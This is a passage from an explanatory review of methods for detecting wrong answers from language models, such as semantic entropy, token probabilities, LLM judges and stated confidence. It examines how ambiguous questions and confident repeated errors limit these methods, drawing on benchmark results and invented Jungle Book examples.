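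A judge has a harder task than the model that compares answers in SelfCheckGPT. The judge needs information about who voiced Kaa to mark "Sebastian Cabot" as incorrect, but the comparing model can check whether two texts agree on the voice actor without it.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared judges with other methods on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, using answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The judges generally performed worst. On SVAMP, a set of school maths problems, the best judge of Gemini's answers had an AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance, while semantic entropy, rescaled to a 0–1 range, had 0.88. Both models are now very old, and the researchers expected stronger judges to do better. Results for P(True), a closely related method, support this expectation. In Kang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, it scored 0.654 with Llama 3 8B and 0.833 with GPT-4o mini.

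### Combining confidence and consistency

Token probabilities and repeated answers supply different information, so several detectors use both. CoCoA, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, multiplies them:

uncertainty = token uncertainty of the answer × average dissimilarity between the answer and the samples.

Token uncertainty can be any score computed from one answer, such as the negative average log-probability. For the ten invented answers about Kaa, suppose similarity is 1 for the same name and 0 for a different one. The average dissimilarity is then 0.4 for Holloway, 0.7 for Cabot and 0.9 for Sanders. If the token uncertainties are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, multiplying them by the dissimilarities gives scores of 0.08, 0.35 and 0.72. Unlike semantic entropy, this score depends on which answer the user sees. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose multiplication for practical reasons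 and did not derive it, but it worked better than addition in their tests.

Bouchard and Chauhan combine any set of scores, including a judge's, by taking a weighted average. They choose the weights using graded answers from the intended application. Their combination ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six benchmarks.

### Which methods do best on well-specified questions?

No family of methods performs best on every task. Kang and colleagues tested many detectors on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and on model-written biographies. Almost all the GSM8K maths problems and most of the TriviaQA questions have a single answer. The table gives AUROC for one method of each main type. MARS is a token-probability score that gives more weight to the tokens that answer the question.

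| Method | Trivia: Llama 3 8B | Trivia: GPT-4o mini | Maths: Llama 3 8B | Maths: GPT-4o mini | Biographies: Llama 3 8B | Biographies: GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.660 | 0.655 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.735 | 0.682 | 0.681 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.833 | 0.670 | 0.658 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.579 | 0.652 | 0.698 | 0.717 |

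Stated confidence is the best of the four on biographies and the worst on maths. With GPT-4o mini it is also the best on trivia, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the task.

Scores that take little computation often match those that take more. Vashurin and colleagues measured the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much answer quality improves as the detector drops the most suspect answers. A detector that drops answers at random scores 0, and an ideal one scores 1. Across four question-answering datasets and three small open models, perplexity scored 0.53–0.63 and semantic entropy scored 0.40–0.48. Combining perplexity with consistency raised the range to 0.57–0.65.

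This seems to conflict with the original *Nature* results, in which semantic entropy beat entropy without grouping. But entropy without grouping also averaged over ten samples, while perplexity scores only the answer the user sees. Vashurin and colleagues think averaging over other answers adds noise, which would explain both results.

For very short answers, the first token may be enough to judge the model's confidence. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a confidence score from the start of a single answer, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets. The score outperformed the other methods, including agreement among ten samples, in five of the six model-dataset combinations and almost tied for best in the sixth. This makes sense when the answer is a name, since "Sterling" or "Sebastian" already shows which actor the model means.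 The advantage was smaller on the dataset with longer and more varied answers.

Extra samples take more computation with reasoning models, because each one repeats a long piece of working. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three such models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. On maths, stated confidence from one run had an AUROC of 0.713. Averaging it over eight runs raised this to 0.814, and agreement among eight answers scored 0.794. A plain average of the two measures reached 0.842 with only two runs. This average also did best with two runs in science and the humanities, by smaller margins. In law, agreement did clearly better than stated confidence, reversing the usual order.

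Semantic entropy does much worse on a more recent commercial model. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on GPT-5.4 and three other models, using up to 200 questions from each of seven datasets. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.507 on finance and law questions and 0.481 on SQuAD, which asks about short passages. Random scoring would give about 0.5. The sampled answers nearly always fell into a single group, which gives a score of 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

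Part of the problem may be that Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of by two-way entailment. Two answers that differ by one digit can have almost identical embeddings. On handwritten cheques, where the error is often a single digit, a variant that keeps the exact similarities instead of forming groups scored 0.774, compared with 0.500 for the standard method. But the variant scored only about 0.54 on the finance questions and about 0.55 on SQuAD, so the grouping can't be the main explanation there.

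Token probabilities remained informative in the same tests. A score that uses them across all ten samples reached 0.721 on the finance questions and 0.745 on SQuAD. Because the service returned only one candidate per token, the score measured only how much the model's average confidence varied between samples. Across all models and datasets, a classifier trained on both kinds of evidence ranked first most often, leading or tying in 11 of 26 comparisons. With so few questions, many of the differences between leading methods are within the margin of error.

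These methods are useful on short questions with one answer. In many tests, they rank a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one in 70% to 85% of pairs, without looking anything up. That is enough to improve what users see. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept only the answers to SVAMP problems with a token-probability score of at least 0.6, accuracy rose from 70% to 85%, though 15% of the answers they kept were still wrong.

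### The assumption behind the scores

Token-probability methods assume that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, it gives its tokens lower probabilities. Consistency methods assume that its sampled answers then differ in meaning. Manakul and colleagues write that samples about something the model has learned should contain the same facts, while invented facts should diverge and contradict one another. Stated confidence and self-judging similarly require the model to rate its answer lower when it lacks the knowledge.

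There is good reason to expect a model's wrong answers to vary across samples when the training text favours no single answer, as with John Smith's profession. There is less reason to expect this when the training text repeats a common misconception, because the model then strongly favours one wrong answer. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that if a model "makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

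Sampled answers can also vary when the model has learned all the relevant facts. If the question leaves out "1967", a model that has learned both casts may name Holloway in six of ten samples and Johansson in the other four. That gives a semantic entropy of 0.97 bits, although every answer is correct for one of the films.

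## What does ambiguity do to uncertainty scores?

Ambiguity can raise an uncertainty score when the model has nothing left to learn, or leave the score at zero when the question still needs clarifying. The Jungle Book question can produce both errors, as in the following invented cases, where a detector samples ten answers and computes their semantic entropy.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Actual situation |
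|---|---|---|---|
| Who voiced the snake? (no film named) | 5 Holloway, 5 Johansson | 1 bit | Each name is right for one film |
| Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film? | 5 Cabot, 5 Sanders | 1 bit | Both names are wrong |
| Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film? | 10 Holloway | 0 bits | The answer is right |
| Who voiced the snake? (no film named) | 10 Holloway | 0 bits | The user may mean the other film |

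A detector with a threshold of 0.5 bits flags the two cases with split answers and passes the other two. Flagging the Holloway–Johansson split is a false alarm, because the model knows both casts. Passing the case where the model answers "Holloway" ten times, though the user hasn't named a film, is a miss. Moving the threshold can't help, because the false alarm scores the same as a real error and the miss scores the same as a correct answer.

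The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it asks "Which film?", the user gets what they need. If it declines to answer or passes the question to a larger model, it has treated an incomplete question as a lack of knowledge in the model. The larger model may also return the same two names.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the real example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two accepted answers, 256 in total and 21 before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy put the chance of a wrong answer at 73.8%.

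Misses can happen because a model has learned only one reading, as Tang and colleagues point out, but they can also happen when it has learned several. *AmbigQA* (2020), which introduced the dataset of that name, uses the example question of when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film's Wikipedia article gives a London premiere on 4 November 2001 and a British and American release on 16 November. A model trained on that article has seen both dates but may still give the later one every time.

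### How several valid answers raise a score

The size of a false alarm follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a question has N valid answers, and a model that knows all of them gives each the same probability, 1/N. Whichever answer it writes, the negative log-probability is

−log(1/N) = log N.

A model that gives N valid answers equal probability has an uncertainty score of log N, which is 1 bit for two answers, 2 for four and 3 for eight. Goloburda and colleagues derive this result for sequence probability, the score that uses the probability of the whole answer. Semantic entropy has the same value because it adds up N equal terms of (1/N) log N. A model that has learned all eight answers therefore looks more uncertain than one that has learned only one and always repeats it.

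Consistency-based uncertainty scores also rise with ambiguity. If a question has N equally likely valid answers, two sampled answers match with probability 1/N, so their average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/N, or 0.5 for two answers and 0.875 for eight. CoCoA multiplies token uncertainty by dissimilarity, so its score rises from 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 with two answers to 3 × 0.875 ≈ 2.6 with eight. Multiplying the two compounds the error because ambiguity inflates both.

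Real models rarely split their probability evenly. If a model gives one valid answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is only 0.47 bits. But when it writes the less likely answer, sequence probability scores that answer at 3.3 bits, although it is just as correct.

*MAQA* found that on general-knowledge questions, the probability of a model's top token fell as the number of valid answers rose, while the combined probability of its top five tokens stayed about the same. This suggests that the probability spread among a few leading candidates rather than to unlikely ones.

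### Knowledge uncertainty as distance from the truth

Tomov and colleagues explain mathematically why these scores work on questions with one answer and why that success doesn't carry over. They compare two distributions over answers that differ in meaning. One is p, the model's own probabilities. The other is p\*, the true distribution, which gives each correct answer its proper share. Their measure of total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

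total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

H(p\*) is the entropy of the true distribution, and it represents input uncertainty. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, represents knowledge uncertainty. It is

KL(p\* ‖ p) = Σ p\*(y) log [p\*(y) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over the answers y. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as the model neglects answers that p\* includes.

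Tomov and colleagues exclude questions that a clarification would settle, but their algebra also works for the Jungle Book question if p\* stands for the share of users who mean each film. If users are evenly split between the films, a model that gives each name a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and no knowledge uncertainty. A model that instead gives Holloway 0.99 and Johansson 0.01 has a lower entropy, 0.08 bits, but a higher knowledge uncertainty, 2.3 bits, so entropy ranks the two models in the wrong order.

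This can't happen as easily when only one answer is correct. H(p\*) is then zero, and knowledge uncertainty reduces to −log p(correct answer). High entropy means that no answer, including the correct one, has a very high probability. In the earlier example, six Holloways, three Cabots and one Sanders gave an entropy of 1.30 bits. If those are the only three candidates, no distribution with that entropy can give any of them a probability above about 0.64, so knowledge uncertainty must be at least 0.6 bits, whichever name is right.

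Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that, among questions with entropy below a chosen threshold,

share with the correct answer at γ or more ≥ 1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × q).

Here γ is the lowest probability the model's top answer can have at that threshold, L is the model's average knowledge uncertainty over all questions, and q is the share of questions below the threshold. For example, if the entropy is at most 0.29 bits, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If L is 0.4 bits and 80% of questions fall below the threshold, the bound is 1 − 0.4/(4.32 × 0.8), or about 88%. Up to 12% of these low-entropy questions could still have a confident wrong answer, and the theorem provides no way to identify which ones.

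The argument extends to ensembles, which are groups of models that answer the same question. Mutual information is the usual measure of their disagreement. It equals the entropy of the group's average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, so it can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction. When a question has one correct answer, strong disagreement therefore guarantees that the group as a whole is uncertain about that answer.

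### Why the guarantee fails

When a question has several correct answers, p\* can spread across them, and the same p can be either perfect or badly wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any model distribution p over K answers. If p\* equals p, knowledge uncertainty is zero. If the only correct answer is the one the model considers least likely, knowledge uncertainty is at least log K. A score computed from p alone has the same value in both cases. For the even split between Holloway and Johansson, knowledge uncertainty is 0 bits if users mean the two films equally often and 1 bit if they all mean the 2016 one.

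Ensembles fail in a similar way. Suppose one model always answers Holloway and another always answers Johansson. The mutual information between model and answer is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, but the models' average prediction, an even split, may be right. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes comparing models in this way but acknowledges that disagreement may not reflect uncertainty when a question has several distinct correct answers.

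The proof covers only scores computed from the model's output distribution, so it doesn't rule out a detector that also examines the question. It also shows only that bad cases exist, and they might be rare in practice. Tomov and colleagues add that ambiguity would do little harm if its extent were known. For instance, if every question had many equally good answers, entropy would be informative again but with its meaning reversed, because low entropy would show that the model was giving some valid answers too little probability. But a detector normally has no information about how ambiguous a question is.

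### Testing the theory on MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗

To find out how common the bad cases are, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p\*. They built two sets, MAQA∗ with 468 questions and AmbigQA∗ with 2,553, by adding answer frequencies to existing datasets. They first reworded each question to ask for one answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Then they searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained a keyword from the question and one of the answers, and used a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. For this question, the passage counts for fuel, heat and oxygen were 32, 31 and 25, which they converted to probabilities of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29.

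Tomov and colleagues tested three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version (after pretraining only) and an instruct version (trained further to follow instructions). The table gives the range, across these six models, of the probability that a detector correctly ranks two questions by the model's knowledge uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance level. TriviaQA is the comparison because they treat its questions as having one answer each.

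| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures whether the model changes its answer. It was designed for questions with several answers, but it did no better than the other methods. Results on AmbigQA∗ are higher partly because many of its questions have one dominant answer. As the entropy of p\* rose, every method became less accurate, and several fell below 0.5 on the most ambiguous questions.

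The problem was worse in larger models. From the 1-billion- to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, semantic entropy's performance improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA∗. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often has none of the answers and produces random ones, so its high entropy does reflect ignorance, while a larger model more often spreads its probability over answers that are all valid.

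Instruct models also produced many misses. For most questions their entropy fell to zero, even when p\* was widely spread. The base versions gave more varied answers and were closer to p\* on average. Most products use instruct models, so a chatbot may be more likely to answer "Holloway" ten times out of ten than to split its answers evenly.

The choice of Wikipedia matters little, since counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions and results. The weakest part of the test is p\*, because how often people write about an answer is a questionable measure of how often a model should give it. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, the counts give Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that gives "Elsa" a probability of 0.99 has a knowledge uncertainty of 1.3 bits by this standard, although that answer would satisfy anyone who asked the question. Scores near 0.5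 show that entropy doesn't track a model's distance from p\*, but they don't measure how well entropy catches false answers.

### Matched questions in "Why Don't You Know?"

Goloburda and colleagues tested more directly how well false answers can be detected, using 539 sets of three matched questions. To make each set, they took a question with several answers from MAQA and used GPT-5 to write three versions of it, which human annotators then checked.

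- **One answer.** GPT-5 added a detail so that only one of the original answers was correct.
- **Several valid answers.** The question asked for any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- **Ambiguous.** GPT-5 took the version with one answer and removed a key detail, so that nobody could tell what the user meant.

The researchers gave GPT-5 a sample to imitate, in which a question about the first club to win three named European football competitions became one about "all three of those tournaments". The annotators had to edit or reject 244 of GPT-5's 592 ambiguous drafts, often because it had removed too much. They kept a question only if no reading was clearly more likely than the others.

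The researchers applied 16 uncertainty scores to five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on at least 98% of a sample of each type. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) averaged over the five models, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. The ambiguous questions have no correct direct answer under the grading rules, so the researchers mixed them with the one-answer questions.

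| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer + ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CoCoA (with token entropy) | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Consistency | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |

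Semantic density measures how much of the sampled probability falls on answers close in meaning to the one the user sees. It was the best score on questions with one answer, but not on the others. All 16 scores did worse on average in every other setting.

The scores moved in opposite directions, as we would expect from the Jungle Book cases. When a question had several valid answers, uncertainty for correct answers rose until it overlapped with uncertainty for wrong ones. The models usually settled on one reading of an ambiguous question, and their uncertainty stayed lower than it was for wrong answers to clear questions.

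The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When questions had several valid answers instead of one, the PRR of semantic entropy rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.611 to 0.640, but fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B. Goloburda and colleagues explain this much as Tomov and colleagues do. A small model may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while a larger one has learned several and alternates between them. For GPT-4.1, the PRR fell from 0.454 to 0.252, but these results rest on few errors, 28 on questions with one valid answer and 44 on questions with several.

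### What counts as an error on an ambiguous question

The models almost never asked for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 19 of the 539 ambiguous questions (3.5%) and Qwen 2.5 14B on four (0.7%). The other three, including GPT-4.1, never did. However, the prompt's instruction to reply in one short sentence and provide only the answer discourages questions, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversation.

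Goloburda and colleagues counted every direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even if it matched the answer to the original question. This rule is reasonable when no reading is more likely than another, but it changes what the test measures. On the mix of clear and ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 gave 28 wrong answers to clear questions and 539 direct answers to ambiguous ones, so ambiguous questions made up 95% of its errors. The share was 75% for Llama 3.1 8B. A detector therefore does well on this test mainly by giving ambiguous questions higher uncertainty scores than clear ones, which these detectors were not designed to do.

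GPT-4.1's stated confidence shows the effect of this rule. Its AUROC was 0.921 on the one-answer questions, by far the best of the 16 scores, but 0.662 on the mixture. The model was prompted for the probability that its guess was correct, so it might reasonably give a high figure when it had settled on one reading and answered it correctly.

How much ambiguity degrades an uncertainty score's performance also depends on the performance measure. On the same mixture, the PRR of GPT-4.1's sequence probability fell from 0.495 to 0.424, but its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.722 to 0.729. By AUROC, sequence probability distinguished ambiguous questions from correctly answered clear ones about as well as it had distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

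The researchers ran a smaller check on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. These models don't supply token probabilities, so the check covered only five of the scores. All five again did best on questions with one answer. On questions with several valid answers, counting the distinct meanings among GPT-5.6's samples gave a PRR of −0.029, slightly worse than dropping answers at random. But stated confidence held up fairly well on ambiguous questions. Its PRR fell from 0.625 to 0.577 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.387 for GPT-5.6, compared with a drop from 0.855 to 0.305 for GPT-4.1. Some models may take a question's ambiguity into account when they rate an answer, even though they didn't mention it when answering.

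### Why *MAQA* found less damage

*MAQA* reached a more favourable conclusion about some of the same scores. Its 2,042 questions cover general knowledge (642), maths (400) and commonsense reasoning (1,000). On general knowledge, token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.749 for questions with one answer and 0.682 for questions with several. The average AUROC of response consistency barely changed, from 0.810 to 0.788. On maths, it was above 0.9 for both kinds of question.

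The difference probably comes mainly from the task. *MAQA* requires all the answers at once, whereas the matched questions and MAQA∗ require only one. A model that has learned the fire triangle can list heat, fuel and oxygen on every run, so its replies agree. If it has to name one component, it may give a different one each time, which produces an entropy of up to 1.58 bits. Asking for the full list removes much of the variation that causes false alarms.

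The grading was also lenient for the scores based on text alone. A list counted as correct if more than half of its items were right, so a list with two right names and one invented name passed. For token entropy, the researchers scored each item separately, using the probabilities at its first token. In the reasoning tasks, models grew more confident after the first item, whether or not the later items were right. Token entropy's performance on the commonsense questions fell to 0.541, not far above chance.

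The models were also older, including Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. If stronger models spread their answers over more valid options, ambiguity could degrade uncertainty scores more in later models. The average for consistency was stable, but the figures for individual models changed a lot. With several answers, the figure fell from 0.816 to 0.621 for Qwen 1.5 7B and rose from 0.758 to 0.850 for Mistral 7B.

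Tomov and colleagues' results are severe mostly because they tested how well scores rank questions by distance from p\*, while Goloburda and colleagues tested how well scores rank wrong answers above right ones. Both studies took questions from *MAQA*, reworded them to ask for one answer, and used the same three instruct models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Semantic entropy scored only 0.53–0.55 on the first task but had an AUROC of 0.74–0.81 on the second. The studies kept different questions and sampled differently, but a gap this wide suggests that a detector can be nearly useless for measuring knowledge uncertainty and still be good at finding false answers. The evidence for this comes from small models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC for false answers fell from 0.847 to 0.648 when several answers were valid.

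Whether ambiguity appears to make uncertainty scores less reliable can depend on how answers are graded. *MAQA* also reports a test of Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, where consistency scored 0.823 on questions with one answer and 0.825 on those with several. The model tended to settle on one reading, even when the prompt said that the question had several answers. Asked which religion has the most followers in Africa, it gave two spellings of the same answer. This confidence didn't lower the detector's result, because an answer that fitted any reading could count as correct. Lenient grading doesn't always hide the problem, though. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also accepted any valid reading, but found that semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.421 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.641 on TriviaQA. Under Goloburda and colleagues' rule, ten identical answers to an ambiguous question all count as errors, even though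 a consistency score gives them the lowest possible uncertainty.

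## Why do confident, repeated errors escape, and what does a second model add?

A language model can give the same wrong answer, with high token probability, in nearly every sample. Suppose a model names Sebastian Cabot as the voice of the snake in the 1967 film in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is 0 bits, the same as if it had named Sterling Holloway, the right actor, all ten times.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't help. If the model's distribution over answers is equally concentrated on a right answer in one case and a wrong answer in another, any score computed only from that distribution will be the same for both. Ambiguity doesn't cause this problem, since the question names the film.

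### What the overlap costs

In the following invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and a detector draws ten samples for each.

| | All ten samples agree | Samples disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 120 | 200 |

If the detector flags every answer whose samples disagree, it catches 120 of the 200 errors and raises 200 false alarms. Users then see 680 unflagged answers, of which 80 (about 12%) are wrong, down from the original 20%. But all 680 have the same score, so any threshold that catches the remaining 80 errors also flags the 600 right answers.

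Even if the detector ranked the 320 inconsistent answers perfectly, its AUROC would be only 0.75. When each right answer is paired with each wrong one, both are unanimous in 30% of pairs, so they tie. In another 10%, only the wrong answer is unanimous, so the detector ranks the pair the wrong way round.

Drawing more samples helps in some cases. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all agree about 60% of the time, but a hundred almost never will. A larger sample can thus distinguish an answer at 0.95 from one at 0.999. This catches errors only if the model gives wrong answers a lower probability than right ones, and a misconception common in the training text may also have a probability of 0.999.

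Unanimous errors are common in some tests. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined questions for which all of a model's samples had the same meaning. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about 44% of these answers were wrong on a set of Chinese factual questions and 25% on TriviaQA. With Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 23% and 14%. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes more generally that current techniques detect consistency rather than correctness.

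### Which detector can catch which error

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers into four groups by whether the model repeats them and whether it gives their tokens high probability.

| Cell | Same answer each time? | Token probability | Detectors that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | High | Consistency, LLM judge |
| Entrenched | Yes | High | LLM judge from another provider |
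| Confabulation | No | Low | Consistency, token probability, LLM judge |
| Knotted | Yes | Low | Token probability, LLM judge |

A model can drift between answers and still appear confident. Several different answers can't all be highly probable, but when only the name varies between samples, the average token probability over the whole sentence can stay high.

Chauhan tested the grid on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 questions from each of four datasets and 15 scores from the three families of detector. One dataset, PopQA, uses fixed wording, such as "What is X's occupation?", to ask about people and things of varying fame. When the person was obscure, a model sometimes confidently repeated a common answer such as "politician". A model that doesn't know the answer therefore doesn't always vary its guesses, because the form of a question can make one guess more likely.

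The evidence for the grid is uneven. For example, 87% of Llama's answers about popular subjects fell in the entrenched cell, as Chauhan predicted. But that figure includes correct answers, and a model should answer confidently and consistently about popular subjects.

On TriviaQA, the best score in each family had an AUROC of 0.79–0.84 with Llama, but 0.65–0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.63–0.67 with Gemini. Chauhan attributes the drop to a larger share of entrenched errors in stronger models. Grading may also contribute. The software marked an answer right if it contained the reference text, and grading mistakes make up a larger share of apparent errors when a model makes fewer real ones.

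### Confident answers to unanswerable questions

The most striking results come from 500 unanswerable questions that Chauhan took from the SelfAware dataset. Chauhan counted an answer as right only if it contained a hedging phrase, such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer", and counted all others as confident fabrications.

| | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrications | 92.8% | 90.6% | 88.0% |
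| Scores with AUROC below 0.5 (of 15) | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Best AUROC | 0.587 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| P(True) on TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.675 | 0.588 |
| P(True) on SelfAware | 0.447 | 0.331 | 0.510 |

With GPT-4o, P(True) usually scored hedged replies as more suspect than fabrications. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.669, but an operator wouldn't know to reverse it only on these questions. Combining scores didn't help either, as AUROC stayed between 0.41 and 0.61 for every combination.

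This evidence doesn't support Chauhan's claim of a universal blind spot, which all output-based methods must have when a model fabricates confidently and repeatedly. A judge that lacks the missing fact can still recognise that nobody could know it. The test also compared fabrications with hedged replies, which don't need flagging. It didn't mix fabrications with correct answers to ordinary questions, so it doesn't show whether the fabrications would look more suspect, which an operator would want to know.

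The data have other weaknesses. Only 36 to 60 of each model's 500 answers counted as right, and replies that explained in unusual words why a question has no answer counted as fabrications. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the chosen consistency score was based on identically worded samples. There were none, but the fitted threshold still classed every answer as consistent, so their entrenched shares of about 72% don't show that the models repeated themselves. Llama's share of 62% doesn't have this problem.

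Chauhan fitted the thresholds for the grid on the same questions used to test it. When the thresholds came from separate questions, the largest cell stayed the same in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some shares moved by up to 12 percentage points. The AUROC figures don't depend on thresholds. All the results are for short answers from models that are now old.

Chauhan recommends that software screen out unanswerable questions before scoring answers. A weak signal in one of Llama's intermediate layers suggests that the blind spot may not affect the whole model.

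### Errors despite having learned the answer

Models are sometimes confidently wrong about facts they have learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) looked for these errors in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

To test whether the model knew a fact, the researchers had it answer each question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the fact as known if all six answers matched the reference. They then put the same question in a different prompt and checked whether the greedy answer became wrong. Some prompts imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and others asked for accuracy. In one case from *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named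 the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

In *HACK*, the three main models answered correctly all six times on about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of the Natural Questions ones. The new prompts caused errors on 4–14% of these known questions. The models were certain in 9–43% of those errors, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. By these figures, Mistral 7B was certain but wrong on roughly 4% of its known questions from Natural Questions and about 1% of those from TriviaQA.

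*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that 10–40% of errors on known facts were certain, meaning that their certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. Further training to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruct model's had at least 0.9.

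Six matching answers are only a practical test of knowledge, so Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues checked it by steering, or adding a vector to a model's hidden states as it runs. Their vector was the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers. Adding it corrected 13–21% of errors on known facts and 5–7% on unknown ones. The gap supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, though most errors of both kinds remained.

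As expected, detectors based on certainty missed many of these errors. *HACK* measures the share of errors each method catches when a model is certain but wrong about a fact it knows. Prompting the model to check itself caught the smallest share, scores based on sampling caught more, and probes caught the most. Adding more of these errors to a probe's training set improved its results by a further 1–5%.

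A detector could look for such errors by varying the prompt, because the model answers correctly under at least one wording. This should work less well for errors the model makes with high certainty, because they recur more often across prompts. Between any two types of prompt, the sets of high-certainty errors overlapped by 13–41% on average, compared with 4–14% for equally large random sets of errors.

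### Are uncertainty scores just clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that these failures occur because the scores are a form of clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Clustering can measure how close together the points in a group are, but not whether the group corresponds to anything real.

Semantic entropy fits this description, as do scores that build a network of similar answers and estimate how many separate groups it contains. The paper also counts P(True) as clustering, because a model's hidden states for answers it rates as true lie close together. This is less convincing, because any useful score computed from hidden states would separate them in some way, and that doesn't make the score a form of clustering.

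The paper also shows how little the scores agree. On a science quiz, the researchers took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) had an overlap of 0.080, where 1 would mean identical lists. Two random lists of that size would overlap by about 0.053. This is worrying if both scores are supposed to measure the same quantity, but less so if they catch different errors, which would help explain why combinations often do better.

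Chen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty score is no use as a safeguard if it reports high confidence in a learned falsehood. They are answering the objection that the score should reflect what the model has come to treat as true, which would make that high confidence accurate. They also reject the objection that AUROC figures show consistency works well enough in practice, because easy cases dominate those figures and the dangerous errors are the stable ones that pass the check.

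The second objection is the better defence, if its defenders don't overstate it. In the invented example, flagging disagreement removes 60% of the errors, which is useful as long as nobody treats the remaining answers as verified. Farquhar and colleagues claimed no more than this for semantic entropy.

The scores that Chen and colleagues criticise seem to fail because they use no evidence from outside the model, rather than because they cluster answers. Chen and colleagues exempt perplexity because it doesn't group answers, but it uses no outside evidence either, and it also fails when a model gives a false answer high probability. They also exempt classifiers trained on labelled answers and comparisons between models, both of which use outside evidence.

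### A theoretical limit

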